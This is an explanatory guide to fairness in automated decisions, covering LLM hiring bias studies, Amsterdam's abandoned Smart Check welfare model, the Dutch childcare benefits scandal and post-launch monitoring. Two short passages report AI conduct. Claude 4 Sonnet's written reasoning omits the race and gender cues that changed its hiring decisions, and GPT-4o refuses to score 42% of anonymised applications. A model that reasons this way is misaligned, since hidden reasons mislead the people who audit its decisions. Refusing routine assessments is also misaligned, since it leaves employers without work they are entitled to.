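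Neither adding a diversity statement nor asking for reasons reliably reduced the differences, and some grew. When pronouns indicated gender, GPT-3.5's hiring decisions showed no significant gender difference under the ordinary prompt, but a clear one with the diversity statement. Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone. An employer who checked only the gap between men and women would have missed that effect.

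*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which tested anonymised résumés in Singapore, also found that asking models for brief explanations slightly raised the average disparity between groups. It rose from 0.065 to 0.072 when models compared candidates directly, and from 0.063 to 0.072 when they scored and shortlisted them.

Some earlier experiments had more encouraging results, but their prompts were unrealistically simple. Karvonen and Marks tested four anti-bias instructions, including a reminder of discrimination law. With a short, generic prompt, gaps in interview rates between Black and White candidates were small or absent. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. Gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared with GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the gap for Mistral Small,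 an open model, grew from 2 points to 11. The racial gaps all favoured Black candidates, and the gender gaps favoured women.

Asking the three commercial models to reason first removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the researchers changed the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. Newer models may respond differently, but these results are another reason to audit a model with the employer's full prompt.

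### Editing what the model represents

Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the model internally. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer. Their method finds the pattern in these numbers that corresponds to race or gender and neutralises it.

1. Run the model on texts about people from each group, and average the activations for each group.
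2. Subtract one average from the other, and rescale the result. This gives a direction, u, along which the groups differ.
3. Find b, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. Whenever the model reads an application, move its activations, v, to the midpoint: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

For example, if White applicants average 4 along the direction and Black applicants average 2, the method sets everybody to 3 and leaves the rest of the information in the activations unchanged.

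The researchers tested this on four open models. Racial and gender gaps fell to under 1 point in most cases and stayed below 2.5 points in all. The directions came from a separate set of artificial texts, but they also worked on real résumés and reduced the effect of college names. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points for two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two.

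This is the best evidence for any language-model remedy, but the method needs access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models usually lack. The tests covered only race (Black and White candidates) and gender (men and women), so they don't show whether the method would work for age or disability. The method also addresses only the effect of group membership itself on the model's output, so harm through proxies such as employment gaps may remain.

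### When equality makes a group worse off

A system can achieve equality by treating one group worse without treating the other any better. Philosophers call this levelling down, a term Derek Parfit popularised. It can happen in the lending example if the lender also wants to equalise false positive rates, the share of people who get a loan among those who would default. With the two thresholds, this rate is 16% in group A and 31% in group B.

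The scores separate good borrowers from bad ones less well in group B, so no threshold can lower its rate to 16% and still give loans to 80% of its good borrowers. To equalize the rates and keep that 80%, the lender has to raise group A's rate to 31% by refusing some high scorers at random and approving some low scorers. The same number of good borrowers in group A would get loans, but so would 74 more people who will default, and nobody in group B would benefit.

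Cruz and Hardt note that requiring strictly equal error rates can make decisions less accurate than they could be for every group but one. In their illustration, allowing error rates to differ by 5 percentage points removed the need for random decisions.

Some egalitarians reply that inequality is bad in itself, even when removing it helps nobody. A more practical reply is that sharing the errors between groups gives an organisation a reason to improve its system, because the errors no longer fall only on a group with little influence. This might work over time, but it doesn't help the 74 borrowers who default in the meantime. The organisation could create the same pressure by not launching the system until it works well enough for group B.

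An organisation that changes its thresholds should report each group's error rates before and after the change. If it reports only the gap between groups, levelling down, which narrows the gap only by raising the error rate of the better-served group, would look like progress.

The objection doesn't apply to every loss. If an employer has ten jobs and gives one more to group B, group A gets one fewer, but somebody in group B gains. That is redistribution, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it is fair.

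### The same score, a different decision

Another objection to group thresholds is that they treat people with the same score differently. In the lending example, 300 people in group B with a 40% chance of repaying get loans, while 100 people in group A with the same chance don't. A refused applicant could fairly ask why her group should matter. US law also forbids group-specific pass marks in employment tests.

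The answer depends on whether the same score corresponds to the same chance of repaying in both groups. Suppose the lender's staff recorded late payments as defaults more often in group B, and the group's middle scorers actually have a 65% chance of repaying. They then meet the lender's 60% standard, and the lower threshold corrects an error in the scores. If 40% is accurate, the lower threshold is a preference for group B and needs a justification, such as making up for past exclusion. It may also harm people it is meant to help, since 180 of the 300 will default.

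However, a single threshold leaves good borrowers in group B with a 32% chance of a loan, compared with 80% in group A. They are refused because the model can't distinguish them from people who will default. The best response is to look for information that makes the difference clear, such as a record of rent payments. That could help group B without denying a loan to anyone in group A who would otherwise get one, so a lender should try it before changing the thresholds.

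### Choosing a remedy, or not building the system

The right remedy depends on the cause of the disadvantage, so the builder should find the cause before choosing a method.

| Cause | What to try first |
|---|---|
| The target leaves out what the group needs or could gain | A different target |
| The training data include few of the group's cases | More cases from that group |
| The labels record unfair decisions | New labels, or reweighting if nobody can relabel the cases |
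| A proxy harms the group but adds little accuracy | A search for an equally accurate model that relies on it less |
| The scores are accurate but predict less well for the group | More informative variables, then group thresholds where the law allows them |
| A language model reacts to names or colleges | Internal editing or a different model, followed by another audit |

Sometimes none of these is enough. An organisation should not build a system, or should withdraw it, in any of the following situations:

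- The people it affects reject its purpose, and the organisation has no good answer to them. Claimants who object to being screened for fraud at all won't be satisfied by equal error rates.
- The only available labels are part of the dispute. A tool that learns from arrests can't settle an argument about whether the police arrest the right people.
- Nobody can measure how it treats a group that it could seriously harm, as when driving data don't identify wheelchair users.
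- Its errors do serious and irreversible harm, and one group still suffers many more of them after every reasonable attempt to help that group.

In less extreme cases, the organisation should compare the system with the process it would replace. Staff also make biased decisions, and a system with a 5-point gap between groups may be better than caseworkers with a 15-point gap. To test this fairly, the organisation should have both decide the same cases and compare their errors for each group. If the staff do as well as the system, the organisation can keep them and spend the money planned for the system on faster decisions or better training.

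## A worked case from start to finish, Amsterdam's welfare screening model

Between 2019 and 2023 the city of Amsterdam built Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city took most of the steps a careful builder would. It consulted claimants, chose a fairness criterion, measured how the model treated different groups, corrected a bias and then piloted the model on real applicants. The pilot went badly and the city abandoned the model. Outsiders can follow the case in unusual detail because the city gave journalists its code and ran tests for them.

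### What the city wanted

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check welfare applications and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. Applicants may wait longer for money during an investigation. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

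Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first check. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find errors in a larger share of them. It also wanted the model to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and perform better than its caseworkers. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) says the aim was to keep people out of debt rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible, since anyone who receives too much has to pay back the excess. The city projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

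Amsterdam's officials had good reason to be careful. The national government had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, and resigned over the scandal in 2021. The city itself had once used a scorecard that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

Smart Check couldn't reject anyone itself, but its flags influenced who was investigated. The city's entry in the national register of government algorithms, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, describes three human steps after a flag. One employee checked whether the case deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision.

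### The claimants' representatives object

In autumn 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others who represent claimants. In response to the committee's comments, the city used fewer variables than it had first considered and left out some that could introduce bias, such as age.

This didn't persuade the committee, which stopped taking part after six months. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It also called the algorithm disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Claimants in the British and American surveys were likewise more reluctant than other people to let AI handle applications.

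Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, thinks the committee would never have agreed, because its members felt too strongly about the benefits system and feared another scandal. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the argument about proportionality. The city had better replies. Caseworkers already checked every application, so the model would not subject anyone new to screening, and it looked for honest mistakes as well as fraud. Lower error rates couldn't have settled this dispute, because the committee objected to the experiment itself.

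The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, and the city went ahead. Elected councillors heard about it only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot.

### Fifteen features and a threshold

Smart Check predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy". It used 15 features, including any previous benefits, the value of the applicant's assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided obvious proxies such as postcodes. They knew the remaining features might still correlate with these characteristics.

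The model was an explainable boosting machine. This kind of model calculates a contribution from each feature, adds the contributions up and converts the total, t, into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−t</sup>)

Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56, which corresponds to a total of about 0.24. As an invented example, suppose an applicant's previous benefits add 0.5, her assets subtract 0.4 and her number of addresses adds 0.3. Her total is 0.4 and her score is 0.60, so the model flags her. An official can see that the addresses made the difference, because without them she would have scored 0.52. The official still has to judge whether having lived at several addresses is a good reason to investigate someone.

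The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that their labels were open to subjective interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose lab the city consulted, warned that a model trained on such records could inherit caseworkers' biases.

The past cases also differed from ordinary applications. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, over half of the training cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population.

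### Choosing the false positive share

The city decided to equalise the false positive share, the fraction of a whole group that the model wrongly flags. Officials reasoned that needless investigations harm people, so every group should face them at the same rate. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured how efficient the model's predictions were rather than the model's overall effect on vulnerable groups.

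The false positive share is also easier to measure, because it requires only the size of each group and the outcomes for people the model flags. To calculate a false positive rate, the city would also have to know how many of the people the model didn't flag had nothing wrong with their applications.

### Both sides have a true number

Lighthouse Reports published these results for the first version of the model.

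| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |

The base rates follow from the last two rows, because dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the proportion of the group with nothing to investigate:

- non-Dutch applicants: 17.68 / 43.88 = 40.3%, so the base rate is 59.7%
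- Dutch applicants: 13.70 / 25.86 = 53.0%, so the base rate is 47.0%

Such high base rates would be implausible among ordinary applicants, so the test cases must have resembled the training data.

Non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate were 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as Dutch ones, but flags on non-Dutch applicants were also right more often, 67% of the time compared with 60% for Dutch applicants. As in the COMPAS dispute, critics can correctly cite the first finding and defenders the second, but here the difference in base rates accounts for nearly all of the gap in false positive rates. If the model's flags had been equally reliable for both groups, and it had caught the same share of applications worth investigating in each, the ratio of false positive rates would still have been 1.67.

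But the base rates depend on caseworkers' judgements. If about a fifth of the "investigation-worthy" labels on non-Dutch applicants were wrong, and all those on Dutch applicants were right, the two groups' true base rates would be equal. Someone who distrusts the labels therefore has reason to distrust the defender's figure too.

The critic's complaint would still have applied if the model had met the city's own criterion. If the non-Dutch false positive share had fallen to the Dutch figure of 13.70%, the non-Dutch false positive rate would still have been 34%, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants.

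### What the correction achieved

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. By the city's criterion, people without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

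The team knew that the project would end if it couldn't correct the bias, so it reweighted the training data. Cases that had deserved investigation counted for less if the applicant's nationality was non-Western and for more if it was Western. For cases that hadn't deserved investigation, the weights were reversed. This weakened the link between nationality and label, as in the hiring example with districts.

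The correction worked by the city's criterion, as the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. According to the Algorithm Register entry, the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

The correction made other gaps worse. The false discovery rate, which is the share of flags that are wrong, was already higher for Dutch applicants, so removing wrong flags from non-Dutch applicants substantially widened the difference. If the correction had cut the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.70% without losing any correct flags, the non-Dutch false discovery rate would have fallen to 28%, against 39.6% for Dutch applicants. A trade-off was likely because reweighting adds no new information about applicants. Lighthouse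 Reports overstates this by calling such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed, since a more accurate model can improve on several criteria at once.

Full-time parents also had a higher false positive rate than people without children, and the correction for nationality widened the difference. The city missed this because its bias analysis didn't consider whether applicants had children. It could have checked, since it later gave journalists results for parents.

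Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials about a similar problem. He wrote that reweighting might reduce bias against migrants overall but leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular postcodes.

### The pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model, this time with flags that could lead to an investigation, and the direction of the bias reversed.

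| | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Gender more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the pilot | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, in tests | About equal | Men |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also failed at its main task, which was to reduce the number of investigations. The number rose instead, and the chance that an investigation would find a problem barely changed. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot.

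### Why the results changed

The mismatch between the training data and ordinary applications probably explains the excess of flags. A model trained on cases that are half positive will overestimate risk where positives are rare. Suppose 7% of real applications deserve investigation. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. The standard correction multiplies these odds by 0.07/0.93, which gives odds of 0.096, or a probability of about 9%. The city would be investigating people whose applications had a 91% chance of having nothing wrong with them. The threshold would have to be about 0.93 for a flag to mean at least a 50% risk.

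This calculation assumes that the harmless cases in the training data resembled harmless cases among ordinary applicants. But those in the training data had looked suspicious enough to investigate, so the exact figures are only illustrative. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was probably too low and that the city could easily have raised it. A low threshold doesn't by itself explain why the bias changed direction.

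Chance may explain part of the reversal. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men (10%) and 98 of the women (12.25%). The women's share would be about 22% higher, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. If the model had wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, the ratio would be about the same, but chance would produce such a gap only about 4% of the time. A percentage difference without the underlying counts isn't enough to show that the bias was real. The city was also comparing several characteristics, which made it more likely that at least one would show a gap by chance.

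Another possibility is that the applicants had changed. The weights corrected a gap between nationalities in old cases. If that gap was smaller among the people who applied in 2023, the same correction would have been too strong and turned the bias against Dutch applicants. This would explain the nationality result better than the gender result, because the city hadn't corrected for gender.

The pilot's pattern also matches that of the caseworkers, who wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. A flag counts as wrong only if staff decide it was, so if staff cleared Dutch people and women more readily, any selection method would look biased against those groups. But staff also checked the first model's flags, and those results showed the opposite pattern. None of these explanations has been tested against the others, and more than one may be true.

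### How reliable the figures are

European data protection law prevented the city from giving journalists individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals for eight groupings, such as gender, citizenship and parenthood. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that the city could have supplied wrong or invented numbers, but it saw no sign of this. The results largely agree with the city's internal reports.

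Its greater concern was that the city couldn't fully reproduce its own work. Officials could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and the new results for the corrected model differed from the city's published ones by more than rounding could explain, although the conclusions were substantively the same. Totals for one characteristic at a time also can't show whether de Zwart was right about migrant women.

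Sources disagree on basic facts about the pilot. Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August 2023, while the Algorithm Register gives April to July. According to the Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports found instead that the model had fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the finding that the model was hardly better than caseworkers is based on different applicants at different times.

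### Back to the caseworkers

Ending the pilot meant returning to a process that the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, finds this hard to accept, because many of de Zwart's objections apply to caseworkers too. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold software to a higher standard than human staff. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council replies that claimants had always said the existing system was discriminatory. Human enforcement can also fall harder on people of foreign background. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* that an internal analysis of fines at the national benefits agency found this pattern.

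The city has taken some steps against bias among its staff. In a 2024 letter to the council (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*), Groot Wassink wrote that the city can't prevent bias entirely because everyone has it. A second person checks every decision on an application. Groot Wassink also announced a trial that would add random checks to those based on suspicion. Random checks would supply the outcomes that Smart Check's training data lacked. But by June 2025 the city had postponed a promised report on human bias several times.

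### What people concluded

City officials drew different lessons. De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. Groot Wassink said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with a model that showed such bias. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser, ruled out using AI again to assess welfare applicants and suggested the city had started with a system that was too complicated.

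The city's executive remained open to using algorithms. In October 2023, shortly before the cancellation, it told the local audit office that well-designed algorithms can be more objective than staff and that a ban was unnecessary (Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023)). It also accepted advice to decide for itself whether algorithms were fair, and to discuss with the council how certain it should be that a system is free of bias. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, thinks those political questions were overlooked amid Smart Check's many protocols. She also asks whether the money spent on the project, which the city estimates at €500,000 plus €35,000 for Deloitte, could have paid for more staff to speak to claimants.

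De Zwart considers the project a bad idea however well the city carried it out, because officials shouldn't use data on past behaviour to judge what people will do. Amnesty International wants governments to stop using risk-profiling algorithms now and lawmakers to ban them (van Trigt 2026, *Amnesty International*). Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, would allow the profiling of welfare recipients, but only under strict conditions and without protected characteristics such as gender.

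Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes a city that followed all the standard advice on responsible AI and still failed, and leaves open whether some uses of AI are incompatible with human rights. The claim that Amsterdam followed all the advice is too generous, because the city used a threshold poorly suited to ordinary applicants, corrected for one characteristic without checking the effect on parents, and continued after the claimants' representatives had rejected the project.

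The city was right to stop, even if the reversal of bias was partly due to chance, because the model led to more investigations without making them much more accurate. One failed pilot can't show that a better-calibrated model would fail too. But even a successful pilot would not have answered the Participation Council, which objected to the experiment before anyone knew its results. De Zwart suggests building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Such a system could still miss some groups more than others, but a person it flagged wrongly would get an unnecessary offer of help instead of an investigation.

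## Watching the system in use and giving people a way to contest it

A system that passes every test before launch can still disadvantage a group later, because its users, the people it is used on and the data it learns from may change. Amsterdam's model, for example, was balanced between nationalities before the city piloted it, but not during the pilot. An organisation therefore has to keep measuring how its system affects different groups after launch. It also has to let people challenge decisions, because its statistics may not reveal every wrong one.

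### Four faults and their signs

| Fault | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| The system moves to a population with other norms | An employer in Japan uses a hiring model that its developer tested only in English | Gaps between groups differ from those in the original tests |
| The population changes | Applicants start writing their résumés with AI | Scores drift although nobody has changed the model |
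| Users misread the score | Officials treat a high risk of a mistake as evidence of fraud | Staff treat people more harshly than the score justifies, or treat the same score differently |
| Decisions create the next training data | Police record more crime where they patrol more | Recorded cases rise with the number of checks, while each check finds about as much in every group |

A simulation in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) shows how changes among applicants could put a group at a disadvantage. Five résumés with human-written summaries and five with AI-written ones competed for four interviews. Candidates who had used the same language model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those with human-written summaries. At 60%, they would get about 2.5 of the four interviews instead of 2. If younger applicants adopted such tools first, older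 ones would lose interviews even though neither the hiring model nor anyone's qualifications had changed.

### How patrols produce their own evidence

In an invented example, two districts each have 200 offences a month. Each police patrol records ten offences a month wherever it works. For historical reasons, six patrols work in the north and four in the south, so the police record 60 offences a month in the north and 40 in the south.

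If software now assigns patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the north will get six patrols again next month and every month after. The records will always match the forecast, so the police will never discover that the districts have equal levels of crime.

The gap widens if the software concentrates patrols more heavily. Suppose it sends eight patrols to whichever district has more recorded crime in total.

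| | Recorded in the north | Recorded in the south | North's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After 1 month | 140 | 60 | 70% |
| After 2 months | 220 | 80 | 73% |
| After 6 months | 540 | 160 | 77% |

An offence in the north now has a 40% chance of being recorded, compared with 10% in the south. Retraining the model on the latest data would make the problem worse.

Dividing recorded offences by patrols exposes the error, because both districts have ten recorded offences per patrol. This comparison is only approximate, since each additional patrol in a district probably finds fewer new offences. A more reliable remedy is to assign a few patrols at random and train the model only on what they record.

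### Testing hiring models in Japan

Most tests of gender bias in hiring models use English prompts and Western résumés. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Rozado in which nearly all of 22 models favoured women. It examines whether models also favour women in a Japanese setting, where women hold only about 11% of managerial positions.

The researchers converted 60 American résumés from finance and healthcare into the standard Japanese format, the rirekisho, and wrote their prompts in Japanese. They made 24 versions of each résumé, using twelve male and twelve female first names, all with the surname Sato. Five models scored each version from 1 to 10 for a high-status job and a low-status one, such as doctor and nurse. They did this under three conditions, for a total of 43,200 requests.

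The results largely matched the English-language finding. With names visible, women's overall scores averaged 0.16 points higher than men's (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.20). Scores are whole numbers, so this is equivalent to the woman scoring one point higher in about one pair in six and tying in the rest. The gap was largest for GPT-4o and smallest for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama's gap was not statistically significant in this condition, although the paper's summary describes all five models as biased.

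Women also scored 0.14 points higher on "Japanese Workplace Cultural Fit", despite Japan's male-dominated corporate culture. So asking a model to apply local norms doesn't guarantee that it will apply them as local employers do.

Hoffstedde and colleagues tried two remedies:

- **An instruction to disregard name and gender** made no significant difference. The gap was still 0.14 points. The researchers tried only one wording, so another might work better.
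- **Replacing the name with a placeholder** removed almost the whole gap. This was bound to happen, because the man's and the woman's applications were then identical. A real rirekisho includes a photograph, so hiding the name alone would not conceal the applicant's gender.

The placeholder also led GPT-4o to refuse to assess 42% of the applications that contained it, so an employer who removes names should count refusals as well as compare scores.

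The experiment is better evidence about how models read Japanese than about Japanese applicants, because the résumés described American careers. It also included no Japanese-developed models. An employer in Japan would still need to test its system on local applications.

### Does human review catch the bias?

Many organisations rely on a person to correct a biased recommendation. Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington tested this safeguard with 528 people in the US (*No Thoughts Just AI*, 2025). Participants had four minutes to choose three of five male applicants to interview. Four applicants were about equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified, so anyone who avoided him had to choose either two White applicants and one other, or one White applicant and two others.

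Each person made one set of choices without AI and three with simulated AI recommendations. The table shows the results for high-status jobs.

| Recommendations | Share favouring White applicants | How often people chose mostly White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased towards the others | 26% | 25% |
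| Only White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Only the others | 0% | 9% |

People matched the AI's bias almost exactly when it was moderate and corrected for it only slightly when it was extreme. Doubting the AI's advice didn't reliably protect them either. When the AI recommended only non-White applicants for high-status jobs, even people who rated its advice as poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly White applicants than they were without AI.

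The study's design may exaggerate how readily people follow AI. The four qualified applicants were about equally good, so a recommendation served as a tie-breaker, and people might resist one that passed over a clearly better candidate. The participants were online volunteers making hypothetical decisions, although hiring experience made no detectable difference. But real shortlists contain close calls too, and a reviewer who sees one case at a time can't easily notice that the close calls all favor the same group.

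The evidence that training helps is weak. Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link a racial group with high or low status. *No Thoughts Just AI* reports that taking the test first could raise the selection of applicants who didn't fit the stereotype by 13%. None of the individual comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant, so employers shouldn't rely on it. The paper also cites research in which people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias, so showing reviewers the system's results by group may help.

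Giving people more of the work may make selection fairer. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared three ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform. Recruiters who searched the CV database themselves produced lists fairer by gender than the AI's, and more deliberation led to fairer results. Participants in the Washington experiment also chose evenly when they had no AI. Having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the recommendation therefore seems sensible, although neither study tested this.

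An organisation can check its reviewers by occasionally giving them test cases with a deliberately wrong recommendation. If reviewers overrule few of these recommendations, or fewer for one group than for others, their approval is a weak safeguard.

### How nationality became a risk factor

Human review also failed in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The Dutch tax authorities pay part of parents' childcare costs in advance and reclaim any excess. In 2013 they began using a model that scored the risk that an application was inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how it worked:

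1. Developers compared past applications that the authorities had classified as correct or incorrect, and used several dozen risk factors.
2. An application received points for each risk factor it met. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and people without it received higher scores.
3. The system approved low-scoring applications automatically. It sent those with the highest scores to an official, and the parents' payments stopped.
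4. The official, who had no information about why the score was high, could label the parent a fraudster.

Whether someone was Dutch changed their score, so nationality was a risk factor. Amnesty International rightly rejects the government's argument that asking only about Dutch nationality didn't make it one. Officials also searched by nationality outside the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

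Officials could misuse the score, which estimated the risk of an inaccuracy, because they could treat even a minor inaccuracy as fraud. The design could also create a feedback loop. Low-scoring applications went through without manual review, so officials were more likely to find errors among the kinds of people the model already rated as high risk. The model's self-learning algorithm could have reinforced that pattern, but Amnesty International doesn't measure whether it did.

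### Who was harmed, and why appeals failed

The scandal affected tens of thousands of families, disproportionately those with low incomes or an immigrant background. Poorer parents had to repay more because they had received more. The scheme covered up to 96% of costs for low-income families and 33.3% for those on high incomes. If two families each had an €8,000 childcare bill and lost the whole benefit over a missing signature, the poorer one would owe €7,680 and the richer one €2,664.

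The difference could also affect how parents had to repay. The authorities automatically recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" for alleged fraudsters who owed more than €3,000, and these parents could not repay in instalments. Some families lost their homes. Amnesty International doesn't blame the model for all this harm. Rules this harsh would have ruined people over small mistakes even if the model had treated every nationality alike.

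Parents had little chance of winning an appeal, for several reasons:

- The authorities refused to say which information was wrong or which document was missing, so parents didn't know what to prove.
- The authorities had to recover enough money to cover the cost of their fraud detection, which gave them a reason to resist correcting mistakes.
- The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld judgments against parents. DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) reports that the head of the data protection authority called these rulings "of an unprecedented seriousness".

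Each parent also saw only their own file, so someone who won an appeal over a missing signature could not have discovered that the model gave non-citizens higher scores.

### Official findings and redress

In July 2020 the data protection authority found that the tax office's use of second nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. In May 2018 the office still held records of second nationality for over 1.4 million people, more than four years after it should have begun deleting them (NL Times, *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality*, 2020). In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had all played a part (DutchNews.nl, 2020).

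The authority fined the tax office €2.75 million in 2021 for discriminatory practices. It fined the office a further €3.7 million in 2022 for a fraud blacklist of 270,000 people, many of them wrongly labelled, according to Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022).

The government promised wrongly accused parents at least €30,000 each and had recognised 33,335 victims by January 2024 (DutchNews.nl, 2024). The redress scheme then developed its own backlog of disputes. By September 2024, it had received about 12,000 objections and settled 3,600 (Universiteit Leiden, *Outcry over unorthodox measures*, 2024).

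Many families are still waiting. One foundation that handles claims for additional damages was completing about 300 a month in September 2026, but it needs to complete at least 675 a month to meet the government's target for the end of 2027 (Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*, 2026). A promised review of every case in which affected families' children went into care is not going ahead for now (EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire*, 2026). On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent (Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*).

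The newspaper NRC, citing seven sources and internal documents, reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 compensated parents were not victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, and that this delayed help for real victims. If NRC is right, the official count greatly overstates how many parents the tax office wronged. Letting people contest a decision before it harms them is much easier than working out years later who was harmed.

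### A monitoring plan

The following plan is for a benefits office that uses a model to choose which applications to investigate. The numbers are examples, and the office should agree its own with claimants' representatives before launch.

**What to log.** For each group, and for combinations of groups where numbers allow, the office should record:

- how many people applied, how many the model flagged and how many flags were wrong
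- what investigators found in a random sample of applications that the model didn't flag
- how often staff overruled the model, and in which direction
- how many people appealed, how many won and how long they waited
- how often the system failed or refused to produce a result
- which version, threshold and instructions were in use

Appeals alone are a poor measure of error. If the model wrongly flags 200 people in each of two groups, and 40 appeal in one group but only 10 in the other, the second group will seem to suffer fewer mistakes.

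Staff can look at the counts every month, but a formal comparison between groups needs enough cases. If the model wrongly flags 10% of one group and 15% of another, the office needs about 690 applications from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the smaller group submits 100 applications a month, collecting that many takes seven months. The office should also repeat its pre-launch tests whenever it changes the model, the threshold or the instructions, or starts using the system somewhere new.

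**When to pause.** The office should set the limit in advance, because the people who built the system will be tempted to explain away a bad result. It might pause the model if the whole 95% confidence interval for the gap between two groups' rates of wrongful flags lies above 5 percentage points. If the model wrongly flags 70 of 700 people in one group and 140 of 700 in another, the gap is 10 points and the interval runs from 6.3 to 13.7, so the office pauses the model. If it wrongly flags 7 of 70 and 14 of 70, the gap is still 10 points, but the interval runs from −1.7 to 21.7. The office can't yet tell whether the gap is above 5 points, and should have a second person check every flag until it can.

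A stricter rule, such as pausing for any statistically significant gap, would cause many false alarms because the office tests repeatedly. Very serious harm to one person should lead to an immediate investigation, whatever the statistics show.

Anyone the model flags should be able to get the reasons, a list of any missing evidence and a new decision from someone who wasn't involved in the first one. Payments should normally continue during the review. Caseworkers, claimants' organisations and the ombudsman should be able to demand a review of the whole system and see its results by group, because individual appeals can't reveal a pattern. One named official should have the power to switch the model off, and the office needs a plan for handling applications without it.

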